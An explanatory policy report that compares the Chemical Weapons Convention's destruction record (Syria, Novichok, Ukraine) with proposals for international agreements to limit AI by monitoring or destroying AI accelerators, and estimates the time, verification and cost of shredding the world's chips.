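After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites, provided documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. The events below come from the OPCW's report, the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* and *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), and Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

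| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | OPCW teams begin visiting suspected sites |
| August 2025 | Inspectors sample decaying barrels buried in soil; laboratories find a chemical warfare agent |
| September 2025 | The UN reports evidence of nerve agents in samples from one site |
| January 2026 | Inspectors visit sites near Aleppo, one of which has lost 75 undeclared cylinders |
| May 2026 | Inspectors find dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, with chemicals and equipment |
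| June 2026 | Syria declares another production facility, two stores, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents |
| August 2026 | Inspectors verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs |
| November 2026 | Inspectors identify what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons |

The May discovery included more than 70 rockets and bombs, according to OODA Loop's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered, Syrian official says* (2026). Some rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the find confirmed that the former government had "withheld information" and tried to mislead inspectors, as Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog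 reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame, according to United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September he told the Security Council that the organisation had dragged the process out for over ten years for political reasons. The new Syrian government does have a motive to incriminate the old one, but inspectors examined the bombs themselves and had doubted the declaration long before the government changed.

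They have found little so far compared with the 1,308 tonnes Syria gave up in 2014. The 42 bombs destroyed in August were empty. The full amount may never be known, partly because Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell and may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's publication that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible.

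Fighting in the region also interrupted the search. OPCW staff left Syria in March 2026 and resumed their visits later that spring. In November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). It planned to pause operations in December and might have to suspend destruction work in Syria. Two months earlier, the American delegate had told the Security Council that a separate trust fund covered the expected cost of the Syrian missions through 2027.

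### Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, and Russia never declared any. On 4 March 2018, just over five months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent.

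The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found it very pure, but the organisation did not say where it came from. British prosecutors charged three men they identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied any involvement, denied having had a Novichok programme and suggested that other countries could have made the agent. Chemists elsewhere could indeed have made it, because a former Soviet scientist had published formulas, so Britain's case depended heavily on tracing the suspects' movements.

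In November 2019 the Conference added several groups of these agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever to the treaty's lists. The change took effect in June 2020. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but listing an agent also requires states to declare the facilities that make it and to stay within strict quantity limits.

That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified a Novichok-type agent. The OPCW confirmed that it was structurally similar to the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. Russia again denied responsibility. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members raised the case at the Executive Council, and 55 states issued a joint statement at that year's Conference, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Russia responded to the questions by asking its own.

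A laboratory could have made enough agent for both poisonings, so neither shows that Russia kept a large arsenal. It is also unclear whether the poison came from an old store or new production. But if Russia was responsible, as the evidence strongly suggests, it had a chemical weapons capability that the inspectors at its seven destruction plants could not have detected.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

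The Convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. States must tell the OPCW which of these agents they hold, but not how much, and they do not have to destroy them. An army can therefore break the treaty by using a chemical in war that it holds legally.

The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that the tear gas CS had been used in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The OPCW did not say who was responsible. Its attribution team, set up under a 2018 decision, covers only Syria, but the same decision lets other states ask for technical help in identifying who carried out an attack on their territory.

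In November 2026 the OPCW published Ukraine's investigation of an attack on Ukrainian troops near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. In the 79-page report, Ukraine blames Russian forces. The OPCW found that Ukraine had handled the evidence to OPCW standards, Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. This supports the reliability of the evidence, but the finding of Russian responsibility is Ukraine's.

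Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. According to RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, he also said that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian forces using toxic chemicals. More than 30 countries called for an end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine, Fenbert (2026) reports in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*.

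Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using chemical munitions, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). The total is Ukraine's own count, as the OPCW has examined only a few incidents. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Russia denied it.

### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

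Under Article IX of the Convention, any member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in that state, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The accused state has some protection. Under a procedure called managed access, it may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, but a small stock could be gone before they reach the perimeter.

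No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The biggest deterrent is probably the risk of finding nothing, which would let the accused state claim it had been cleared. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and could face a retaliatory request to inspect its own military facilities. Members also have milder options, such as the formal questions that Britain and its partners put to Russia about Navalny and that several members recently put to Sudan.

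The Sudanese case followed a Washington Post report that the authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. In November 2026, Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as OPCW Director-General, said she had offered Sudan technical help to investigate, according to Sputnik (2026), another Russian state outlet. Such offers avoid a confrontation, but they work only if the suspected state cooperates.

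Challenge inspections probably would not have solved the problem in Syria, because the right to visit any site is most useful to inspectors who know which site to visit. The Council's 2013 decision already let inspectors visit undeclared sites that other members identified, and they still could not establish what Syria had hidden until its government fell.

### Old munitions and new production

The destruction totals exclude some weapons because the Convention never required states to recover them. After the Second World War, the Allies dumped captured German munitions at sea. The Baltic alone contains roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical munitions, and fishing crews sometimes haul up lumps of mustard agent. Belgium and France still dig up gas shells from the First World War. These weapons endanger people and the environment, but corrosion has left most of them useless to an army.

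The ability to make new weapons is a greater concern. States destroyed or converted their declared factories, but they could not destroy the knowledge of how to make the agents. Many of the ingredients and much of the equipment also have civilian uses, such as making pesticides. The OPCW inspects chemical plants but cannot watch them all continuously. The Convention also lets each member hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

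Rebuilding a large arsenal would still be hard to hide. A state would need tonnes of ingredients, plants to make the agent and fill munitions, secure storage, and troops trained to handle the weapons. Making a few kilograms for an assassination requires far less.

### Arsenals and small stocks

Supporters of the Convention can point to the 72,304 tonnes of destroyed weapons. Russia and the United States no longer have depots full of nerve agent to use in a major war, and terrorists can no longer steal shells from the Russian depot at Shchuchye.

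Even in Syria, removing the declared stockpile probably saved lives. The attack on Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. Later attacks killed far fewer, such as around 90 at Khan Shaykhun and 43 at Douma. Most of them used chlorine, which is much less lethal than sarin. A government with hundreds of tonnes of sarin ingredients could have killed many more people, though foreign military pressure may also have restrained it.

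Critics can reply that the treaty did least where a government still wanted the weapons. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, notes that chemical weapons are generally thought to have little military use, yet they have killed thousands of people since 1993. Russia and the United States may have found it easier to give up weapons they no longer expected to need. Assad's forces were using chemical weapons when Syria joined the Convention, and they kept enough to keep using them.

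The treaty therefore worked much better against large arsenals than against small secret stocks. How serious that weakness is depends on the harm a small stock can do. A few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people in a crowded place, but they cannot replace the thousands of tonnes that the two largest possessors once held.

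## What have proposals for AI agreements said about destroying chips?

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of AI accelerators working together. These chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and a large data centre full of them is hard to hide. Some researchers therefore want an international agreement to limit AI development by controlling the chips. They worry mainly that companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it.

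The most detailed proposals would keep most chips and have inspectors check how their owners use them. In these proposals, destruction is mainly a way to dispose of broken chips or a threat against a state that cheats. A few people want states to destroy working chips too, and some of them also want states to destroy the factories. As of December 2026, no government has adopted any of these proposals.

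### A draft treaty from 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and supervise training above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train.

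The draft limits unmonitored chips because their number determines how fast someone could train a banned model in secret. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One NVIDIA H100 accelerator performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under good conditions. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the supervised level and two years to reach the banned one. A data centre with 100,000 would reach the banned level in under three hours.

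The draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 of these cost about $500,000 in 2025). Under Article V, states have 120 days to find every such cluster on their territory, place it in a declared facility and give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They must update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned if inspectors can monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

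The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even on the draft's own timetable. Under an appendix, authorities are expected to find clusters of over 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those over 1,000 by day 10 and those over 100 by day 100. But they would have two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100, about 20 months longer than Article V permits. The early steps would still bring most of the world's AI computing capacity under monitoring, because most AI chips are in a few very large data centres.

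### When the draft calls for destruction

Article V(7) covers chips that are broken, defective or surplus. They count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. States may destroy chips only under oversight, and owners need permission to salvage or resell the parts. The draft leaves destruction methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

Without this rule, a state could report thousands of chips as broken, remove them from the register and then repair them for a secret project. The appendix suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them in.

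Other articles deal with working chips:

| Situation | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing something prohibited | The owner switches them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off |
| A member breaks the agreement | The coalition's council may require it to give up AI hardware |
| A state appears to be building superintelligence | Other states may sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware as a last resort |
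| A member withdraws | During its 12 months' notice, it hands over or permanently disables its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The withdrawal clause could lead to the peaceful destruction of all of a country's working chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires a departing state to give 90 days' notice.

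The clause would be hard to enforce against a state that left to build superintelligence, because it would need its chips. The draft's commentary cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It suggests stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if its owner withdrew.

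### Why the draft keeps most chips

The draft would keep chips mainly because people benefit from the AI services that run on them. A ban on training larger models would still let companies offer the ones they already have, which should make the agreement easier for governments to accept. Access to chips also gives states a reason to join, because members could buy and use them under supervision while outsiders would usually be refused.

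But Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips makes breakout faster. A state that decided to ignore the agreement would already have the hardware and might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If states had decommissioned both their chips and the supply chain that produces them, rebuilding could take "a decade or more", and other states would probably notice the construction. Scher and colleagues still doubt that this extra time clearly justifies giving up all AI chips, because they think inspectors can track the chips and check their use.

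The estimate of a decade depends on dismantling the supply chain too. If only the chips were destroyed, existing factories could start replacing them at once. The estimate also assumes that training methods stop improving. According to research cited in the draft, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do as much in four years as 81,000 can today. The draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training, but such a ban would be harder to verify than the destruction of a chip.

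The case for keeping chips therefore depends heavily on monitoring. An Oxford University report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), supports the draft's optimistic view, concluding that states could verify limits on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need new monitoring hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trusted to check sensitive computations without revealing them.

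Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips, because today's chips have no tracking or usage controls that could resist a determined government. Inspectors could restrict some uses by simple means. For example, connecting chips with slow network cables would make large-scale training impractical, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

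It is harder to check what a finished model is doing. An AI could help researchers design a better AI without any prohibited training. According to the draft, the models that existed in August 2025 were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. Models have become far more capable since then, which makes monitoring harder and strengthens the argument for removing chips.

### Destroying an agreed fraction

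Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reached an agreed level of capability. Inspectors could easily confirm that a chip had been destroyed, but they might struggle to confirm that a working chip was not being used to advance AI.

Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because it would leave chips available for safety research and ordinary business. The bargain is mainly an option for governments that want to slow AI development but cannot agree on how to monitor it.

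Each side would need to know roughly how many chips the other had. Greenblatt expects that intelligence agencies could estimate this to within 5 per cent, partly because states will probably not start hiding chips until late, so normal business records will exist. One respondent was less confident. Public estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50 per cent, and China might reasonably distrust records from American manufacturers.

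The same respondent pointed out that a small counting error matters more as the cuts get deeper. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and the agreement requires it to destroy 90 per cent, leaving 10,000. If the other side has missed 5 per cent of the original stock, the country ends up with 15,000, or 15 per cent instead of 10. The table extends the example to other cuts:

| Required cut | Chips allowed | Uncounted chips | Chips remaining | Excess over the limit |
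|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 | 10% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 50% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 500% |

These figures assume that the agreement sets the number of chips a country may keep. If the country instead destroyed 90 per cent of the 95,000 chips its rival had counted, it would have 14,500 left, nearly the same number.

A modest cut would therefore work even with imperfect counts, but the delay would be short. If the world's stock of chips were doubling every year, destroying half would set it back by one year and destroying 90 per cent by a little over three. States would also have to limit production to achieve a longer delay.

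Destruction is also easier to verify only for chips that inspectors know about. A state could hide some, as Syria hid chemical weapons, and hidden chips would escape an agreement to monitor chips as well as one to destroy them.

Another objection is that destroying AI chips permanently gives up the civilian work they could do. During the discussion of Greenblatt's idea, someone recommended studying the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia reduced their nuclear arsenals. A critic called this a bad analogy. A country gets almost no economic benefit from warheads beyond those it needs for deterrence, although it can dilute the uranium in some of them to make reactor fuel. But even old AI chips can do useful civilian work.

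This is a good reason to prefer monitoring where it works. The reason is weaker where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, because even the Institute's draft would require those chips to be switched off. An idle chip might be useful again one day, but until then it produces nothing, and its owner could use it to break out of the agreement.

### AI 2040: keeping chips under threat of destruction

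The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, has since published *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the plan on 9 July. Its six authors include Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a year-by-year story of what the organisation thinks governments should do. In the story, companies would have created superintelligence in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

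The recommended course, Plan A, keeps existing chips and allows companies to make many more. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The plan estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

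Plan A keeps the chips partly in the expectation that the agreement will not last. Alexander points out that the START treaties and their successor lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked for barely two years. The plan therefore uses the time to build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, under tight security, and sets them to work on making superintelligence safe. That requires a great deal of computing.

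The growing stock of chips would become a danger if the agreement collapsed, a problem the research organisation Forethought calls "dry tinder". Its paper *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the concern that a race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than if the two countries had never tried Plan A.

How much this matters depends on the risk without an agreement. According to Forethought, if superintelligence is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, a faster race can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress fairly slow, the extra chips could greatly increase that risk.

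Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's AI computing capacity but would expect to lose its own in return. The threat is meant to discourage either side from leaving the agreement and racing ahead with the chips it has built up.

A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether governments would accept this. The two countries would each be giving a rival the power to cripple much of their economy, yet the plan has no formal procedure for settling disputes before either uses that power. The signal for using it would also be less clear than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also gain by destroying both sides' chips.

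A member of the Plan A team replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better system, and that even the plan's loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it does not explain why either government would agree to become so vulnerable.

The critique also objects to keeping chips on privacy grounds. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to the data centres that run most of the world's AI. If businesses and individuals relied on AI for nearly everything, officials could potentially read almost anything they did with it. The plan promises stronger privacy for a small share of this computing, but according to the critique, little would stop a government from dropping that promise. The author who replied argued that the likely alternatives would be worse, except for a near-total halt called Plan S.

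### Plan S and the case for dismantling factories

Plan S would stop most AI development instead of managing it. In the online discussion of its release, one of the plan's authors called it "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A", according to the AI Futures Project's announcement page. The main weakness of Plan S is that the shutdown agreement would probably break down eventually, and the AI race could then restart if the chips and factories still existed.

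Several readers wanted to destroy hardware. One suggested that China, the United States and its allies destroy a large share of their existing chips, along with the factories that make them. They would also destroy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the equipment for building those machines. They would disperse the engineering teams so that their shared expertise was lost. If the agreement later collapsed, a government would have to rebuild the whole industry before it could resume the race.

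Another reader proposed a more gradual version. States would stop making advanced lithography machines and then shut down the existing ones. The number of powerful chips would fall as old ones wore out, and governments could buy back others and either destroy them or use them for scientific simulation. The reader expected this to return chip technology to roughly its 2005 level. The plan would be politically harder than shutting down AI alone because it would affect all computers, not just those used for AI.

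A third approach would restrict the supply of new chips without destroying the old ones. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion favoured tight limits on supply while letting research into better algorithms continue, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. The Institute's draft offers much less ground for optimism, because it treats improving algorithms as a serious threat to any limit on chips.

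One AI 2040 author agreed that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that it could give a secret project a bigger advantage. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little because everyone else would have far more. If the other chips were gone, the same project could be the most powerful in the world. By 2040 it might have improved its algorithms enough to be only a few years from automating AI research, while governments were still negotiating how to restart development safely.

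Destroying chips and factories would therefore protect best against a state that openly left the agreement, because that state would have to rebuild first. Destruction would protect less against a state that had hidden chips from the start, because its chips would become more valuable as others were destroyed. By the plan's estimate, 1.5 per cent of existing chips could stay hidden, and these would be the only chips left if states destroyed the rest.

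## Would destroying AI accelerators be as slow and costly?

Shredding the world's AI accelerators would probably take between a few months and a few years. The chips are safe to handle, and companies already sell machines that break up similar hardware. But replacing the equipment would cost roughly $890 billion, far more than the chemical weapons programmes spent. Private companies own most of this equipment.

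| Factor | Chemical weapons | AI accelerators | Does the chemical record carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Leaks and explosions could kill workers and neighbours | Dust and electronic waste | No |
| Method | Purpose-built plants, some with untested equipment | Commercial shredders, perhaps adapted | Mostly not |
| Permits | Years of disputes over incinerators | Ordinary recycling permits, but probably lawsuits from owners | Partly |
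| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | No |
| Civilian value | Almost none | Very high | No |
| Counting | 8.6 million munitions and containers | About 25 million chips | Yes |
| Replacement | Slow, and hard to hide on a large scale | About a year at the current rate of production | Yes, and limits on production matter more |

Accelerators can be destroyed faster than chemical weapons in large part because they are less hazardous. The US Army needed explosion-proof rooms, emergency plans for nearby residents and a permit for every furnace. A company shredding accelerators has to control dust and send the scrap to a recycler, as it does with other electronics.

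But the hazard also made residents near the depots want the work finished, because a leak could have killed them. An accelerator earns money for its owner every day it runs, so the owner gains from delay. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry.

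Funding problems could also delay destruction, as they did at Pueblo and in Russia. If a government promised to compensate owners, its legislature would have to approve the payments, and owners might refuse to hand over their chips until it did.

### Breaking a chip beyond repair

Data-centre operators already pay specialist firms to destroy old storage drives, mainly to protect the data on them. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes guidelines for this, and the firms advertise that they follow them.

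Solid-state drives, which store data on chips, are the closest comparison to accelerators. SEM, which makes shredding machines, warns in *Hard Drives vs. SSDs* that shredders designed for magnetic hard drives can leave these chips intact. It recommends cutting solid-state drives into particles of 2 millimetres or less. Recycling Today describes machines that do this and are small enough for two to fit in one vehicle, so a firm can bring them to the hardware.

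These practices are meant to make data unreadable, but destruction under a treaty would have to ensure that the processor never works again. The processor in a large accelerator is a thin piece of silicon about 3 centimetres across. Smashing the circuit board around it would not be enough, because a skilled workshop might move the processor to a new board. Disabling it with software would be hard for inspectors to check and might be reversible.

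Cutting up the processor solves both problems. Shredding it to 2-millimetre pieces would leave more than 200 fragments, and nobody could rejoin circuits whose wires are thousands of times thinner than a hair. Coarser shredding would also ruin most processors, but a few might pass through whole. Workers would probably have to remove the heavy metal heat sink first, since the shredders were designed for lighter items.

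Shredding a processor would meet a much stricter test than the Convention's requirement that destruction be "essentially irreversible". Unlike neutralised nerve agent, a shredded processor needs no second treatment, and a recycler can melt down the metal.

### Ruling out decoys

A bin of fragments does not show what went into the shredder. An owner could destroy broken or cheap boards, claim credit for working accelerators and keep the real ones. Inspectors would therefore have to identify each accelerator first. They could combine commercial practice with methods from the OPCW:

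1. Compare the owner's register of serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records.
2. Disconnect the cluster from outside networks, while the accelerators are still installed, and have it run a set calculation. Cheaper chips would take longer or use a different amount of power.
3. Put a tag on each tested accelerator that shows any attempt to remove it.
4. Follow each tag from the rack to the shredder.
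5. Scan the tag and serial number, watch the accelerator go in, check the size of the fragments and sign a certificate.

Much of the fourth step is already routine. Data Destruction, a company that destroys hardware for data centres, advertises serial-number tracking from the rack to final destruction, with GPS on any vehicle that takes equipment off site (*Data Center Decommissioning & Cloud Migration*). But such firms work for owners who want the hardware destroyed, whereas treaty inspectors would have to allow for an owner who is trying to cheat.

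Inspectors could test whole clusters at once, but could examine the silicon closely only in a sample. If a fraction *f* of the accelerators are decoys, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a country presents 2.5 million accelerators and 10,000 are decoys, 750 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1,000 are decoys, inspectors need about 7,500 checks for the same confidence. They would have to choose the samples themselves, after the owner had presented the batch.

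Each check also has to be reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses security features built into chips, which could help to prove a chip's identity, but a state may not trust features designed by a rival's supplier. Inspectors could also scan a chip's layout and compare it with the design files, but the paper lists this among the problems that still need research. Until such scans are reliable, inspectors would depend mainly on performance tests and sales records.

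All these checks apply only to accelerators that the owner presents. As in Syria, they could not reveal what a government had left out of its declaration.

### How long would the shredding take?

Epoch AI lists 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the list covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. That implies about 34 gigawatts worldwide.

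The five largest sites use 0.9 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so 34 gigawatts would supply about 37 million. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. If the stock has since grown 2.5- to 3-fold a year, it is now 37 to 42 million. Both estimates are close to 40 million, though Epoch AI's range for its coverage (30 to 79 per cent) allows for 22 to 57 million.

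The number of physical chips is lower, because many are more powerful than an H100. According to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the New York Times estimated in July that there were about 20 million and expected the number to double roughly every nine months. At that rate there would be 27 million by December. The count probably grows more slowly than capacity, so 25 million is a reasonable guess.

Shredding rates are available for drives but not for accelerators, and they come from companies selling the service. Phiston's *Data Destruction for Data Centers* advertises a machine that shreds more than 1,000 hard drives an hour. Data Destruction's *Data Center Industry* gives a rate of 5,000 drives a day, including documentation. This slower rate is the better guide because a treaty would require a record for every chip.

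| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 40 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's figures |
| Accelerators | 25 million | July count, brought up to date |
| Weight of the accelerators | 50,000 tonnes | Assumes 2 kg each, with board and heat sink |
| Weight of the complete servers | 500,000 tonnes | Assumes 20 kg per accelerator |
| Work at the rate for drives | 5,000 team-days | 5,000 accelerators per team per day |
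| Work at a tenth of that rate | 50,000 team-days | 500 accelerators per team per day |
| Time with 100 teams | 50 to 500 working days | The two rates above |
| Cost of destruction | $2.5 billion | Assumes $100 per accelerator |
| Replacement cost of servers and networks | $890 billion | $26 billion per gigawatt |

The accelerators alone would weigh less than the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that states destroyed under the Convention. Even at the slow rate, 100 teams would finish in about two years.

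The number of inspectors could limit the pace more than the number of machines. With five inspectors per team, as at the later chemical weapons plants, the job would take between 25,000 and 250,000 inspector-days. The OPCW spent 15,519 inspector-days verifying destruction in 2005. At that rate, the job would take between about 1.6 and 16 years, so a quick programme would have to recruit and train hundreds of inspectors before it started.

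These figures leave out testing, transport, negotiation and lawsuits, any of which could take longer than the shredding. Albania needed more than two years to prepare for five months of destruction.

### Who would bear the loss?

Chemical agent was worth almost nothing, so nearly all the money went on destroying it safely. With accelerators, most of the cost would be the loss of the equipment itself. On the estimate above, destroying the equipment would cost about 0.3 per cent as much as replacing it. If destruction cost $1,000 per accelerator instead of $100, the figure would still be under 3 per cent.

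The $890 billion is based on Epoch AI's estimate that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Uncertainty about coverage gives a range of $520 billion to $1.4 trillion. The central figure is about 20 times what the United States and Russia together spent destroying their chemical weapons, before allowing for inflation. It is also close to one year's investment in AI, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion in 2026.

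Second-hand equipment is normally worth less than new, which would reduce the bill. But about 60 per cent of the capacity came into use within the past year, and rental prices for AI chips rose by around 30 per cent in early 2026, so owners could argue that their hardware had kept its value. The buildings and power connections, which cost another $12 billion per gigawatt, would survive but might be hard to use for other computers.

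A few owners would receive most of any compensation. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter. Having so few owners would make the chips easier to count, because a few companies would hold most of the sales and location records.

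Many of the companies that would lose the most own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use. Paying Microsoft or Amazon for destroyed servers would not compensate OpenAI for losing the means to serve about a billion users. Lenders might also have claims, since some owners will still be repaying data centre loans long after the facilities open.

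The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts would have to decide whether an order to destroy dangerous equipment counts as a taking. Compensation would move the loss from shareholders to taxpayers without reducing it.

The loss would also fall unevenly between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If each country destroyed all its accelerators and paid its own costs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons, the United States would bear about $640 billion of the loss and China about $90 billion. The United States would also give up a large lead, which China might see as the main attraction of the deal.

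Owners would offer their oldest chips first. A target based on the number of chips would reward this, because chips differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts Google's TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100s and the older TPU v5e at about 0.2, so destroying one v7 removes as much capacity as destroying eleven or twelve v5es. A target in H100-equivalents would encourage owners to start with their most powerful chips, much as the Convention's targets by weight led Russia to start with its largest munitions.

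### What if destruction ran ten or fifteen years late?

Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons ten years after the original 2007 deadline, and the United States sixteen years after it. The Convention banned production and states had closed their factories, so the stockpiles did not grow in the meantime, and destroying a tonne of sarin removed as much of the problem in 2017 as it would have in 1997.

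*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock of sold chips tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so manufacturers sold about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5 times again, they will sell about 33 million in 2026.

The table shows the share of world capacity that today's 40 million H100-equivalents would make up after a long delay, if production continued and no chips wore out.

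| Production after 2026 | Share after 10 years | Share after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Spending stays flat, but chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year | 2% | 0.6% |
| Stays at 33 million H100-equivalents a year | 11% | 7% |

The first row is unrealistic over such a long period. Even if chips improved by 30 per cent a year, spending would have to almost double every year and would exceed today's world economic output in about seven years. The other two rows are more plausible, and today's stock is still a small part of the total in both.

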